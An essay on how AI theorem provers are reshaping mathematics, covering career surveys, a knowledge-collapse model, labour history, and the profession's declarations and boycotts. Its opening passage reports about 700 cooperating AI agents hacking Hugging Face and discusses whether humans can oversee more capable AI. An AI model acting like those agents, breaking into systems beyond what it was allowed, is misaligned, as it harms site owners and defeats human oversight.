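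Loh argues that AI needs human oversight because nobody can read a large model's intentions from its artificial neurons, whereas older software followed instructions that programmers wrote out. He also points to an incident in which about 700 cooperating AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He accepts AI that outperforms people, as long as people can still control it. That would require putting an expert in charge at every point where an AI system could do serious harm, from banking to drinking water, and Loh expects the number of these points to grow much faster than the number of experts. AI companies would then have to slow down to the pace of the people who can oversee their systems, or disasters would slow them down.

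The same reasoning is supposed to save mathematics. If AI were better than people at everything from pure research to its applications, only the axiom would give anyone a reason to keep mathematicians. Under the axiom, people who care about humanity have to steer the research, and they need a community of mathematicians to do it.

Sahai (2026), a cryptographer at UCLA, reached nearly the same conclusion a few days later in *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians*. He imagines an AI system that designs a one-terawatt fusion power plant on principles nobody had thought of, with robots ready to build it. The system might prove that the plant is safe, but the proof would apply to a mathematical model, and somebody has to judge whether the model matches the real plant. People would need to know how failures spread, where the stored energy goes when the plant shuts down, and whether the materials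 behave as the model assumes. Sahai wants society to have groups of mathematically trained people it can call on for such questions, and he expects each major breakthrough to occupy several research groups for a term or a year.

The most obvious difficulty is that a need creates a job only if somebody pays to meet it. The owner of a water system who leaves a control post empty saves the wages, while the town bears much of the risk. Projectionists benefited from sound film because theatres couldn't open without licensed operators. Loh's experts would probably need similar protection, such as laws that require a qualified person at certain controls, or insurers who refuse cover without one. Loh explains why such rules would be wise, but not whether governments would adopt them before a disaster, or keep them when a competitor did without them.

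An expert overseeing a machine must also be able to tell when it is wrong. Chess players on human–computer teams lost that ability as engines improved, because most of their objections to the engine were mistaken. If AI becomes as capable as Loh expects, an overseer in a power station might be in the same position. His remedy would then conflict with his own observation that a less capable species has never kept control over a more capable one.

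*Maths face à l'IA* (2026), Actu Alt Plus' French summary of Loh's post, reports his reply to the suggestion that other AI systems could do the overseeing, which is that the problem is one of trust. That is a fair point about two similar models, which might make the same mistakes or work together. It is weaker against simple tools that people can check, such as Lean's kernel, thanks to which nobody had to read 17 million lines to be sure of the Riemann hypothesis. As such tools do more, one person can cover more control points, so the elasticity calculation applies to oversight as well. If each overseer can handle ten times as many points, there must be ten times as many points to keep the same number of people employed.

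Sahai responds to this objection by saying that human biology limits how quickly people can understand something deeply. He grants that a person's involvement doesn't automatically improve a decision. His case depends on the belief that people should understand the reasons for decisions that change their world, even when a machine could decide better. Most people would probably agree in the case of a terawatt power plant, and pay for that understanding. They might not pay for the same care over thousands of routine decisions, which would have to provide Loh's large numbers of jobs.

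It's also unclear how many of these jobs would go to research mathematicians. As Loh says, his argument applies to every industry, and a control point in a bank needs somebody who understands banking. Braverman wants mathematically trained people spread through industry, government and daily life, as a kind of defence in depth. That would be a good reason to go on teaching mathematics to many students, and it would help the departments that teach them. The experts themselves would mostly work on water, money and electricity. A doctorate in number theory might prepare someone well for such a job, as it has for jobs in finance, but the employer would not be paying for research in number theory.

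## What is already happening to young mathematicians?

Loh and Sahai both expect society to need many more people with mathematical training. Those people would have to come from today's students, and in the autumn of 2026 many students were wondering whether to leave. Three doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, surveyed them for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, published on 29 October. More than half of the respondents said they would rather leave than spend their careers digesting AI proofs.

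### What the survey asked

DeepTech reports that the three had planned to survey only their own department, so that they could write to its leaders about the trouble AI was causing students. People passed the questionnaire on, and 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions, most of them American, answered anonymously. Almost all of them answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released its hundreds of results, and before anyone knew that the Riemann hypothesis was about to be settled.

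The career question was whether "the probability of you continuing in academic math after your PhD/postdoc" had "increased or decreased over the last couple of months". *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) quotes the question and takes the answers as a sign of a dying field. The table combines Romero's figures with those in Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026). Percentages are shares of the people who answered each question.

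| Subject | Unfavourable answer | Favourable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 69.9% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a tenure-track post | 76.3% harder | 6.9% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Using AI for research | 54.8% dislike it | 31% like it |

The first row shows the direction of the change but not its size. Suppose each of 100 students had a 60 per cent chance of staying, and the chance then fell for 70 of them. If it fell to 55 per cent, about 57 of the 100 would stay on average, but if it fell to 20 per cent, only 32 would. Another answer gives a better idea of how many will leave. Although 81 per cent had considered changing their plans because of AI, only 8 per cent, about twenty people, had decided to change them, and 56 per cent were undecided.

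Most respondents use AI even if they dislike it. Of those who gave details, 85 per cent search the literature with it, 68 per cent look for mistakes, 54 per cent prove particular results and 13 per cent have had it write complete proofs. More than 60 per cent pay for a subscription themselves. About 17 per cent, or some 46 people, spend $200 a month ($2,400 a year) of a student's or postdoc's income on the most expensive version of ChatGPT. DeepTech attributes this spending mainly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish. Baker, who is well established, finds AI a fantastic tool "at this stage in my career".

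Avigad found in August that the people he talked to worried less about jobs than about how AI would change the experience of doing mathematics. Asked how they would feel if AI solved a problem they were working on, 86 respondents said "very unhappy" and 6 "very happy". Yet solving problems ranked only third among their reasons for choosing mathematics, after understanding a field deeply and creating or appreciating beauty. Most of them probably think that they come to understand a field by working on its problems, so they would lose that way of learning if AI solved the problems first.

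One respondent explained the gloom about jobs with a calculation. A university can pay a postdoc $40,000 a year, or it can give a professor $2,000 worth of computing. The $2,000 would not buy much if every problem were as hard as those in OpenAI's October release, where each result cost roughly $1,000 to $11,000, including failed attempts. But $40,000 would buy about 4 to 40 such results, and few postdocs prove four theorems of that quality in a year. The weakness of the calculation is that it counts only theorems, while universities also create postdoctoral posts to train future professors.

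Students finishing doctorates now could hardly have planned for this. Someone who finished in 2026 after the median 5.8 years began in about 2020, before ChatGPT existed. The blogger seewoo5 (2026), a graduate student at Berkeley, recalls a 2025 meeting to design the hardest mathematical test for AI at the time in *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI*. About 35 mathematicians, mostly professors and postdocs, brought research-level problems with answers that a program could check. The stronger versions of ChatGPT solved many of them in 15 minutes.

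### What 268 volunteers can show

If Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff had drawn their 268 respondents at random, the margin of error on the 69.9 per cent would be about 5 or 6 percentage points. But people chose whether to answer, and those worried about AI are more likely to fill in a form about it. If people whose chances had fallen were twice as likely to answer as the rest, the true share would be about 54 per cent. If they were five times as likely, it would be about 32 per cent. Nobody can say which is closer, because there is no record of how many people saw the questionnaire and ignored it. The 69.9 per cent could also be too low, since anyone who had already left mathematics was unlikely to receive the questionnaire.

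The mood was different at the International Congress in July, where Understanding AI interviewed more than twenty mathematicians, from well-known professors to students about to start graduate school. Many were optimistic. They were not a random sample either, because people who travel to a congress tend to be doing well, and they were interviewed before most of the summer's results. Even so, their optimism is a reason not to read 70 per cent as a figure for the whole profession. The survey does show that well over a hundred young mathematicians in many departments had come to think they were less likely to stay. In Koberda and Kontorovich's account, Koberda, a professor, sometimes lies awake wondering whether there will be any jobs for mathematicians in a few years, and has friends and students looking for jobs now.

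### Keeping quiet

Mathematicians have traditionally talked openly about unfinished work, partly because a listener would need months to make progress on it. The written comments describe a research group that welcomed a visitor and explained a problem it had been struggling with for months. Everyone agreed to work on it together without AI, but a few days later the visitor emailed the group's leader a complete proof written by AI.

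Some respondents now avoid discussing their current work at conferences or online, and leave suggestions for future research out of their papers. Even conversations over tea have become guarded. Their caution is understandable, since a sentence that once gave rivals a head start of weeks can now be enough for them to find a proof. Another respondent said that several papers their collaborators were writing lost their value when AI companies announced results this year.

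Relations with senior colleagues have also changed. Students complained that when they took a problem to their supervisor, they were often told to ask AI. Others had received AI-generated proofs to check from several professors. Checking someone else's proof can be good practice, but these young researchers had expected to be collaborators and felt they were doing quality control instead. More than half rated their departments poorly on dealing with AI, and most departments had no clear rules on how much AI a paper may use or how hiring committees should judge its use.

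### Cuts that came before the provers

American science had other troubles after a new administration took office in January 2025. The administration froze nearly all federal grants for a time, cancelled some, dismissed staff at the science agencies and began revoking student visas. *Before the Exodus?*, a working paper by Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026), grew out of a study of how biomedical laboratories organise their work. Postdocs kept bringing up their anxiety in interviews, so in March 2025 the researchers sent a short questionnaire to more than 13,000 doctoral students and postdocs. They received 916 replies, a response rate of about 7 per cent.

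They asked how likely people were to stay in academia, how likely they were to stay in the United States, and how satisfied they were with having pursued a doctorate. Each question came twice, once for the present and once for six months earlier. Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026) gives the results. The share likely to stay in academia fell from 66 to 44 per cent, the share likely to stay in the country from 93 to 72, and the share satisfied or neutral about the doctorate from 92 to 76. (The paper's abstract says that barely half now expected to stay in academia, which doesn't quite fit a fall to 44.)

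People may remember the past as better than it was. About a quarter of the respondents had answered the satisfaction question before the end of 2024, and their old answers showed no such bias, but this check did not cover the question about staying in academia. Sadun also pointed out that people do not always do what they say they intend.

A third of those who had planned an academic career gave it up within six months, in a field and at a time when AI had little to do with it. A big fall in young researchers' confidence is therefore not by itself evidence that AI caused it. In the mathematics survey AI was probably the main cause, because the question covered a couple of months in 2026, long after the first shock over funding, and the 81 per cent had considered changing plans specifically because of AI. But money was still short, and people answering a questionnaire about AI may blame it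 for worries that have several causes. Nearly 70 per cent also feared that funding for pure mathematics was moving to private AI laboratories, so some of them saw AI and the shortage of money as a single problem.

Figures for doctoral places fit the funding explanation better. Agarwal, in *Study Shows Early-Career Scientists in the U.S. Are Rethinking Their Future*, written for the Association of American Universities, reports that uncertainty over federal money cut doctoral admissions at major research universities by 15 per cent across all subjects. American visas for foreign students fell by a third in 2025, and nearly half of the country's doctorates in science and engineering go to people born abroad. In mathematics, Michael Harris counts 200 places lost this year, about a tenth of the number of doctorates American universities award annually in the subject. These figures cannot show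 how the provers affected mathematics, because Harris was writing in Boston Review before AI made its first major discovery in May, and students who started in the autumn had applied around the end of 2025. The first applicants who know about the events of 2026 are applying this winter, so the first useful figures on applications should appear in 2027.

AI's effect on the job market is just as hard to judge, because new mathematics doctors were already finding it harder to get posts before AI could do much research-level proving. Some mathematicians have moved to AI companies, but no one has measured whether this is a trend. Jacob Tsimerman announced at the ceremony where he received his Fields Medal that he was joining OpenAI to work on AI safety. Colin Defant, a combinatorialist at Harvard, began a residency at the start-up Axiom while writing about a summer research programme for undergraduates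 in Duluth, Minnesota. Such moves benefit the people who make them, but each may also leave students with one fewer supervisor.

### Why entrants may matter more than posts

When AT&T automated its switchboards, most of the girls who would have become operators found other jobs, and the telephone system worked well without them. Young people who avoid mathematics may do equally well elsewhere. But mathematics cannot continue without some of them, because much of what mathematicians know is *tacit knowledge*, skill and judgement that people pass on by working together and never fully write down. A student learns from a supervisor which examples to try first, when a gap in an argument is serious, and when to give up.

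A university that closes posts can reopen them a few years later, but only if there are still trained people to fill them. In a profession where people work from 30 to 65, with equal numbers at every age, 71 per cent of the original number would still be at work after ten years without new entrants, and the profession might look fairly healthy. But the youngest would be 40, and a student starting a doctorate then would need almost six years to finish it and several more to become an independent researcher. Small specialisms with a handful of experts would be in danger much sooner.

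Economists have studied the same problem in firms. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) discusses a 2025 model by Ide in which companies save money by automating entry-level tasks, but growth later suffers because novices no longer pick up tacit knowledge from experts. Similarly, a professor who gives a lemma to an AI model instead of a student gets it proved sooner, but the people who would have worked with that student in fifteen years' time are worse off.

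Problems for beginners are also becoming harder to find. The organisers of the Duluth programme look for them by going through every new combinatorics paper posted online. Defant, Hodges and Kravitz (2026) write in *All Quiet on the AI Front* that the number and kind of papers are changing so dramatically that the organisers may have to stop doing this, and suggest, perhaps half seriously, that an AI assistant could do the first sorting.

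### Litt's worst case

In early August about forty mathematicians met at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco to discuss what people would do once AI surpassed them at research. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto gave a talk there called "The End of Mathematics". The Philadelphia Inquirer describes his worst case, in which AI produces so much advanced research that there is little incentive to keep human experts. High-quality research then ends and "human expertise in mathematics is totally lost". Litt thinks this outcome is unlikely, but likely enough that mathematicians should not wait to act.

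Good research could end even while machines are producing theorems. This could happen if nobody is left who can tell the important results from the rest, because then nobody would have a reason to pay for either. It would take a long time. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes the warning "If we don't adapt, there's just no more math in 50 years", which roughly fits the length of a career. If nobody entered the field after this year, the youngest of this year's new PhDs would be nearly 80 by then.

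*Navigating the AI crisis* argues more narrowly that mathematics is by definition something people do, so machines can no more take over all of it than they can take over all dancing. It warns, however, that it might become virtually impossible for a person to pursue mathematical expertise professionally. That seems the more plausible danger, because amateurs would still enjoy proofs in the evenings, while knowledge that takes a decade of full-time work to acquire would disappear.

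### A model of knowledge collapse

Acemoglu and colleagues use a model to show how a community could lose its knowledge even though everyone in it behaves sensibly. Each generation in the model lives for one period, and everyone has a task that requires two kinds of knowledge. *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a summary from MIT's Stone Center, illustrates the two kinds with the example of an investor. General knowledge, such as the difference between shares and bonds, is the same for everybody. Specific knowledge, such as how much risk this investor can bear, concerns one person's case. The model assumes that specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge.

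People decide how hard to study. Studying teaches them about their own case and, as a by-product, adds a little to the general knowledge that later generations inherit. Each person's addition is so tiny that nobody takes it into account. AI gives people advice about their own case. In simplified notation:

```
accuracy on one's own case:          Y = Y₀ + a·e + T
next generation's general knowledge: 1/X′ = 1/(X + b·E) + d
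```

Here *Y*₀ is what a person knows beforehand, *e* is their effort, and *T* is the accuracy of the AI's advice. *X* is the accuracy of general knowledge now, and *X*′ is its accuracy a generation later. *E* is the whole generation's effort, *d* measures how fast old knowledge goes out of date as the world changes, and *a* and *b* are constants. When *T* rises, extra study adds less to a person's chance of getting their own case right, so people study less. *E* then falls, and the next generation inherits less general knowledge. Since specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge, that generation has even less reason to study.

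An invented example shows why the last step matters. Suppose the stock of general knowledge is 100 units, a fifth of it goes out of date each generation, and study replaces those 20 units. If AI halves people's effort and nothing else changes, they replace only 10 units each generation, and the stock settles at 50. But if effort also shrinks in proportion to the stock, people replace only half of what is lost, so the stock falls by a tenth each generation, to 90, 81 and 73, and eventually to almost nothing.

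In the full model, slightly better AI can help at first because people immediately make better decisions. Beyond a certain accuracy, the loss of general knowledge outweighs this benefit, and beyond a higher threshold the community eventually loses all its general knowledge, however much it started with. Because a small stock of knowledge goes out of date more slowly than a large one in the model, complete collapse is possible only if effort falls by more than 4 per cent when the reward for it falls by 1 per cent. Students deciding whether to start a doctorate may well react strongly, because half a doctorate is worth little, but nobody has measured how strongly.

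Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that people have begun to contribute less in places where knowledge used to accumulate. Programmers ask and answer fewer questions on Stack Overflow now that they can ask an AI, and people read and write less on Wikipedia about subjects that ChatGPT covers well. Mathematics differs from these cases because theorems do not go out of date, so *d* is zero and general knowledge in the model can never fall. Provers also add to general knowledge, which the basic model rules out. In an extension where AI generates some general knowledge by itself, the community still loses most of its own effort, but the stock of general knowledge no longer falls to zero.

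The model fits mathematics better if general knowledge means what living people understand. This understanding does go out of date as experts retire, and a proof in 17 million lines of Lean adds nothing to it until someone has worked out the idea behind the proof. The number of proved theorems could then grow every year while fewer and fewer people could use them without a machine's help.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations are identical and never overlap. Real communities include older people who go on teaching, and people who differ in how much they want to learn. Both would make mathematics sturdier than the model suggests. Some people will study number theory whatever it pays, and tenured professors can keep a subject alive for decades after the jobs for beginners have gone, though only if someone comes to learn it from them.

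The model implies a temporary moratorium on this kind of AI until general knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent limit on its accuracy. No government is likely to limit provers for the sake of a few thousand mathematicians. Sharing knowledge also makes collapse less likely in the model. Acemoglu and colleagues divide society into "islands", whose inhabitants learn only from one another, and find that knowledge survives better on larger islands. In the model's terms, the survey's respondents who no longer talk about their unfinished work are making the islands smaller.

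## What can a threatened profession do, and what are mathematicians doing?

Governments have seldom banned a machine to protect the people it replaces, so threatened workers have usually had to rely on *leverage*, meaning what the other side would lose if the workers refused to cooperate. English textile workers, American printers and American musicians all tried to use leverage, but they had very different amounts of it.

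### Machine breakers, printers and musicians

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. In Nottinghamshire, where the attacks began in 1811, stocking makers objected mainly to employers who used wide knitting frames to make cheap, shoddy goods. They smashed those employers' frames and often left others alone. The law forbade trade unions, so the workers could not strike openly, and the historian Eric Hobsbawm called their method "collective bargaining by riot". Some employers raised pay for a while.

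The Yorkshire croppers opposed the machine itself. They trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, and were well paid until the shearing frame let less skilled people do the job. In April 1812 they attacked a mill at Rawfolds, whose owner had armed guards, and two of them died of their wounds. Parliament had just made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the troubled districts. The authorities in York hanged seventeen men the following January. E. P. Thompson quotes figures showing that mechanical shears in Yorkshire increased from 100 in 1806 to 1,462 in 1817, when only 763 of 3,378 croppers had full work. Once the frame worked, mill owners needed nothing from the croppers, so the croppers' only leverage was the damage they could do, and the army could limit that.

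American printers did much better. In 1887 compositors still assembled type by hand, as they had in the sixteenth century. Then newspapers began to buy the Linotype, a keyboard machine that cast whole lines of type in metal. An operator could set in an hour what took a hand compositor at least four. Barnett (1926), in *Chapters on Machinery and Labor*, estimates that about 7,500 Linotypes were running in the United States and Canada by the start of 1904. After allowing for machines that ran several shifts and for a shorter working day, he calculates that they could do the work of 36,000 hand compositors.

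Far fewer people lost their jobs. In 1895 a union official in New York reported that 15 offices with 293 Linotypes employed 968 printers, down from 1,512, so each machine had eliminated fewer than two jobs on average. Cheaper typesetting then led publishers to print much more, and newspapers grew larger. Printers and publishers generally believed that by 1900 the newspapers that had installed the machines around 1895 employed as many printers as before.

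The printers' union accepted the Linotype from the start, but ruled in 1889 that only trained printers could run it. Its local branches won weekly pay instead of piece rates and usually an eight-hour day, down from about ten hours for hand compositors. They also agreed to temporarily lower wages for printers learning the machine, so that employers could afford to retrain them. Apprentices would have learned faster, but the union kept them off the machines almost entirely until 1903, to save the new work for men who would otherwise have had to leave the trade.

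The printers probably had leverage because a large share of compositors belonged to the union and publishers could never recover newspaper sales lost during a strike. Publishers could also afford the printers' demand, because a Linotype saved money even at a printer's wages. But the printers' rule determined only who would run the machines, while the number of jobs depended on how much print readers wanted.

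The musicians' union had already lost its fight with sound films when its president, James Petrillo, stopped members from making records on 1 August 1942. Record companies had stockpiled recordings. They also recorded singers, most of whom weren't in the union, with vocal groups instead of bands. But the public wanted new songs, and nearly every professional instrumentalist was in the union. Decca gave in after about a year. Victor and Columbia held out until November 1944, a few weeks after Petrillo refused President Roosevelt's request to end the ban.

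The companies agreed to pay the union a small royalty on each record, which it spent on hiring members to give free concerts. In 1947 Congress outlawed funds controlled solely by a union. After the union's second recording ban in 1948, the companies paid into an independent trust fund instead, which still pays for free concerts. None of this brought back the cinema orchestras, but musicians who never made a record did get a little of the money that recordings earned. The companies paid because they still needed those musicians' colleagues to make new records.

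### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians have learned societies but no union of that kind, and they began with a statement of principles. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* came out on 2 June 2026. It grew out of a September 2025 conference at Leiden University, attended by about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists. Sixteen of them drafted it over eight months. Michael Harris, one of the sixteen, wrote in his newsletter, Silicon Reckoner, that drafting took longer than planned. The drafters' relations to AI varied a great deal, and they debated at length how much the declaration should cover.

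The International Mathematical Union, which represents mathematicians from all countries, endorsed the Leiden Declaration. More than 2,100 people signed within ten days, a response that *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026) called unprecedented. The declaration's *Signatories* page listed 4,487 names in early December, including professors, doctoral students and some people from other fields.

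The drafters hold that mathematicians can choose whether and how to use AI. They ask those who use it to disclose their tools, take full responsibility for correctness and citations, and name only humans as authors. They want learned societies to set common rules for publishing and refereeing, insist that results appear in refereed journals as well as in press releases, and write model contracts that let authors keep their papers out of AI training. They want governments to regulate the AI industry and pay for public computing. They also want laboratories for automated mathematics that are independent of companies, and they ask companies to let their mathematicians speak openly about company policy.

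The declaration has no means of enforcement. It warns that AI will often harm students and early-career researchers most, yet surprisingly it makes no recommendations about how universities should hire or how many doctoral students they should train. It also doesn't ask companies to pay for human mathematics, as the record companies paid for concerts. And it reflects the AI of May 2026. Its advice to policymakers not to "believe the hype" was reasonable about press releases, but by September it was badly wrong as a guide to what the models could prove.

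### Refusing to take part

Others wanted mathematicians to refuse AI altogether. Tasmin, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, wrote *Mathematicians need to act* in anger on the day OpenAI announced the non-sofic group. Tasmin agrees with the declaration but thinks it doesn't go far enough, and urges mathematicians not to work for AI companies, check proofs for them or accept their free subscriptions, and for now not to ask a model to prove anything new.

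Weinreich (2026), a specialist in algebraic dynamics (Silicon Reckoner, *News, rumors, gossip*), argues for "total opposition" in *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*. He argues that mathematicians value solving problems more than having solutions, and that a paper matters because it certifies that its author completely understands something. Writing the paper is part of reaching that understanding, so a person who only reads and passes on a machine's proof has not done the work. He compares such a person to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure of at least a win or two draws, but neither result means anything.

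Weinreich also rejects the assumption that mathematicians will have to use AI to keep up. He points out that they govern themselves and can change what they reward. He wants departments to reserve some posts for people who avoid AI, and to give AI-free papers more weight in tenure decisions. For journals he suggests replacing authorship with *co-ownership*. Anyone who could show an author's level of understanding of a paper could claim a share in it, even after publication, and journals would check the claims. He admits that checking would take immense amounts of time, because explaining a whole paper to a sceptical audience can fill a graduate course. He hopes that mathematicians who no longer write papers will have the time.

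Boaz Barak replies in an essay for Windows on Theory that anyone who cares about applying mathematics can't ignore results that came from AI. He also points out that Weinreich doesn't explain whether an AI-free paper could cite them. Since November, a number theorist who works without AI has had to decide whether to use the Riemann hypothesis as a theorem, keep writing "assuming the Riemann hypothesis", or try to prove it again by hand.

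About 150 mathematicians wrote to Weinreich in the six weeks after he circulated the essay, and their response led to the Association for Human Mathematics (2026), which began in September. Its members promise not to work with commercial AI companies or publish text that a model has written. They can also promise not to use AI in research at all. In early October, the association's *Members* page listed 808 people, 532 of whom had made this optional promise. The other 276 can still ask a model for a proof, as long as they write the paper themselves.

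The most famous mathematician to work this way is probably Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist in Bonn. In *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, published by the IMA, a British mathematical society, he says that mathematical ideas, like children, need years of care, and that he no more wants AI to develop his ideas than to educate his children. This choice is easier for Scholze than for a postdoc whose rivals use the best model on sale.

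Many more people have protested without promising to abstain. On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, reports it as a sign of growing alarm. It had over 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). In one of those responses, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. But he argues that what counts as understanding has changed before, and that a whole community may have to interpret a machine's proof, as happened with the classification of finite simple groups. On 21 September nine leading mathematicians formed a group to advise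 AI companies on mathematics, but the companies are free to ignore its advice.

### Judging people instead of papers

Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT start from the opposite view to Weinreich's. In their October essay, they write that "there is no button to opt out" and that this is a particularly exciting time to be a mathematician, although they respect colleagues who avoid AI. They expect mathematicians to explore a much larger subject with AI's help, interpret what it finds, and repair and formalise the existing literature. They want to end the "ownership culture", in which mathematicians build careers on priority and publication lists.

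They propose that universities base hiring on sustained mathematical contact with candidates, through talks, discussion, mentoring and joint work, and not on papers alone. They would also rely more on oral examinations in graduate training, where a student who has handed in a model's proof might be unable to say what happens when one of its assumptions is dropped.

Weinreich disagrees with Etingof and Gerovitch about nearly everything, but all three want to reward understanding that a person can demonstrate. Koberda and Kontorovich want the same, and jokingly call their version the Hiring Value Theorem. They point out that hiring will test it, because everyone can see who gets the jobs.

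Baker, who sits on several editorial boards, sees a consensus forming that journals should judge the mathematics and disregard how much of it AI did. If journals did this, hiring committees would have to find their own evidence of a candidate's ability. The main obstacle is time. If 300 people applied for one post and five professors spent an hour with each, that would take 1,500 hours of professors' time. A committee would therefore still need a quick way to choose the ten it invites, and the quickest is to look at papers. Talking to candidates can improve the final choice much more easily than the shortlist.

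Some universities have begun with disclosure rules. According to *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026), Auburn University requires students to disclose their use of AI in graduate research and writing and get their advisory committee's approval. Illinois State University requires them to disclose it in theses and comprehensive examinations. These rules depend on students being honest, but an oral examination can also catch those who lie about using AI.

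Etingof and Gerovitch also outline an AI-assisted research laboratory as part of graduate training, in which a group thinks about a problem together, uses AI carefully and checks its output. Students would practise judging a model's work, and the laboratory might restore some of the open conversation that fear of rivals has discouraged. It would change who decides what students work on. Weinreich observes that mathematics students largely choose their own problems, whereas in a laboratory science the head of the group usually controls the money and sets the plan. A laboratory would also need a computing budget, which would favour rich departments.

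### The futures discussed at OpenAI

The mathematicians who met at OpenAI's offices in early August heard about other futures besides Daniel Litt's worst case. The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession* quotes Sébastien Bubeck, who helped organise the meeting, on several of them. In one, mathematics becomes more like software engineering, and AI helps hundreds of people work together on one problem. In another, it becomes like physics, where people pool enormous resources to solve the hardest problems, and an AI model serves as the particle accelerator. Mathematicians might also become like museum curators, choosing among AI's discoveries. Bubeck also suggested that the field might turn to AI safety.

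Large teams could employ many people if the problem needs them. But ten thousand agents worked on Navier–Stokes with only a few staff to direct them, which suggests that agents may fill most places on such a team. Software is also a discouraging example for mathematicians who want to choose whether to use AI. Tasmin has a friend in software engineering who had to use ChatGPT to keep his job, and who now spends much of his time reading poor code written by models.

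The comparison with physics depends on who owns the instrument. Governments built the big accelerators, and physicists decide together how to use them. Tasmin finds a similar arrangement acceptable for mathematics, and imagines a field stuck on a conjecture for 80 years voting on whether to use AI on it, much as astronomers share a telescope. Money need not be the obstacle. If the Navier–Stokes computing cost $5 million, that is about 2 per cent of the National Science Foundation's annual spending on the mathematical sciences. But OpenAI used an internal model that nobody outside the company could rent, so mathematicians would need a public model of comparable strength or a contract for access. Otherwise the companies would decide which problems the models are used on.

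Museums employ few curators and do not hire more when artists paint more pictures. Curators of theorems would therefore need a funder who cared which theorems were chosen, and a company might prefer to leave that choice to its own staff or another model.

### What mathematicians can withhold

The musicians won because the record companies needed their labour every month. AI companies need much less from mathematicians. Scientific American notes that almost every modern mathematics paper is free to read online, so a model can learn from past work whatever its authors decide now. Training also does not depend heavily on new papers because, as the Leiden drafters point out, companies can train models on computer-generated problems too.

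Mathematicians could keep new ideas secret. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) compares AI systems to the aliens' spies in Cixin Liu's novels, because anything a mathematician posts may end up in their training data. But secrecy would hurt colleagues more than companies. Gamburd compares the mathematical literature to common land that the companies have enclosed, and fears that mathematicians will go back to guarding their results. In the sixteenth century, Tartaglia gave Cardano his solution of the cubic equation only after Cardano swore to keep it secret. Journals and academies later helped to end this kind of secrecy.

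Tasmin argues that the companies still need mathematicians to check proofs, write them up and lend them prestige. This was truer in August than it is now, because Lean and a few volunteers could confirm the Riemann proof within a day. Companies do still want help understanding their results, and public praise from famous mathematicians. But they would lose these only if nearly everyone they might ask refused, and a company that needs thirty referees can still find them. The Association for Human Mathematics had 808 members worldwide, while Braverman estimates that the United States alone has 8,000 academic research mathematicians. Weinreich himself complains that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google funded First Proof, the project that tests their models, and that some of the money went to research grants for its referees.

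Mathematicians have more influence inside universities. Barak observes that universities largely defer to scholars' judgement of each other's work. Mathematicians decide what counts as a doctorate, sit on hiring committees and review tenure cases, much as the printers' union decided who could run a Linotype. The table sorts the main proposals by who would have to agree to them.

| Proposal | Who has to agree | Prospects |
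|---|---|---|
| Oral examinations, longer interviews, more weight on talks | One department | Can start now, at a cost in professors' time |
| Disclosure of AI use | A department or journal | Easy to require, hard to verify |
| Posts for people who avoid AI | A department and its university | Possible, but relies on candidates' word |
| Co-ownership of papers | Journals and many willing examiners | Too slow for most papers |
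| Public AI laboratories | Governments or foundations | Affordable, if they can get a strong enough model |
| Keeping papers out of AI training | Companies, or courts that compel them | Too late for past papers |
| Boycott of AI companies | Almost every expert they might hire | Unlikely to work |

The proposals that a department can adopt on its own concern whom universities hire and how they train students. They can't determine how many mathematicians a university employs, because deans decide that, mostly based on teaching. The printers kept their numbers because people bought more newspapers, and a department can't increase demand for theorems by changing its rules.

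Mathematicians can gain leverage by withholding their teaching. Tarik Aougab's *Navigating the AI crisis* advises graduate students to think about the politics of labour and organise with others at their university. At many American universities, doctoral students teach much of the calculus curriculum and mark the exams, and some already belong to unions. A university would notice within days if they stopped work mid-term, but it might take years to notice if they stopped proving theorems. They could use that leverage to bargain for longer contracts or protected research time. It would weaken if universities handed the teaching to AI tutors, so students and lecturers have good reason to bargain over that before it happens.
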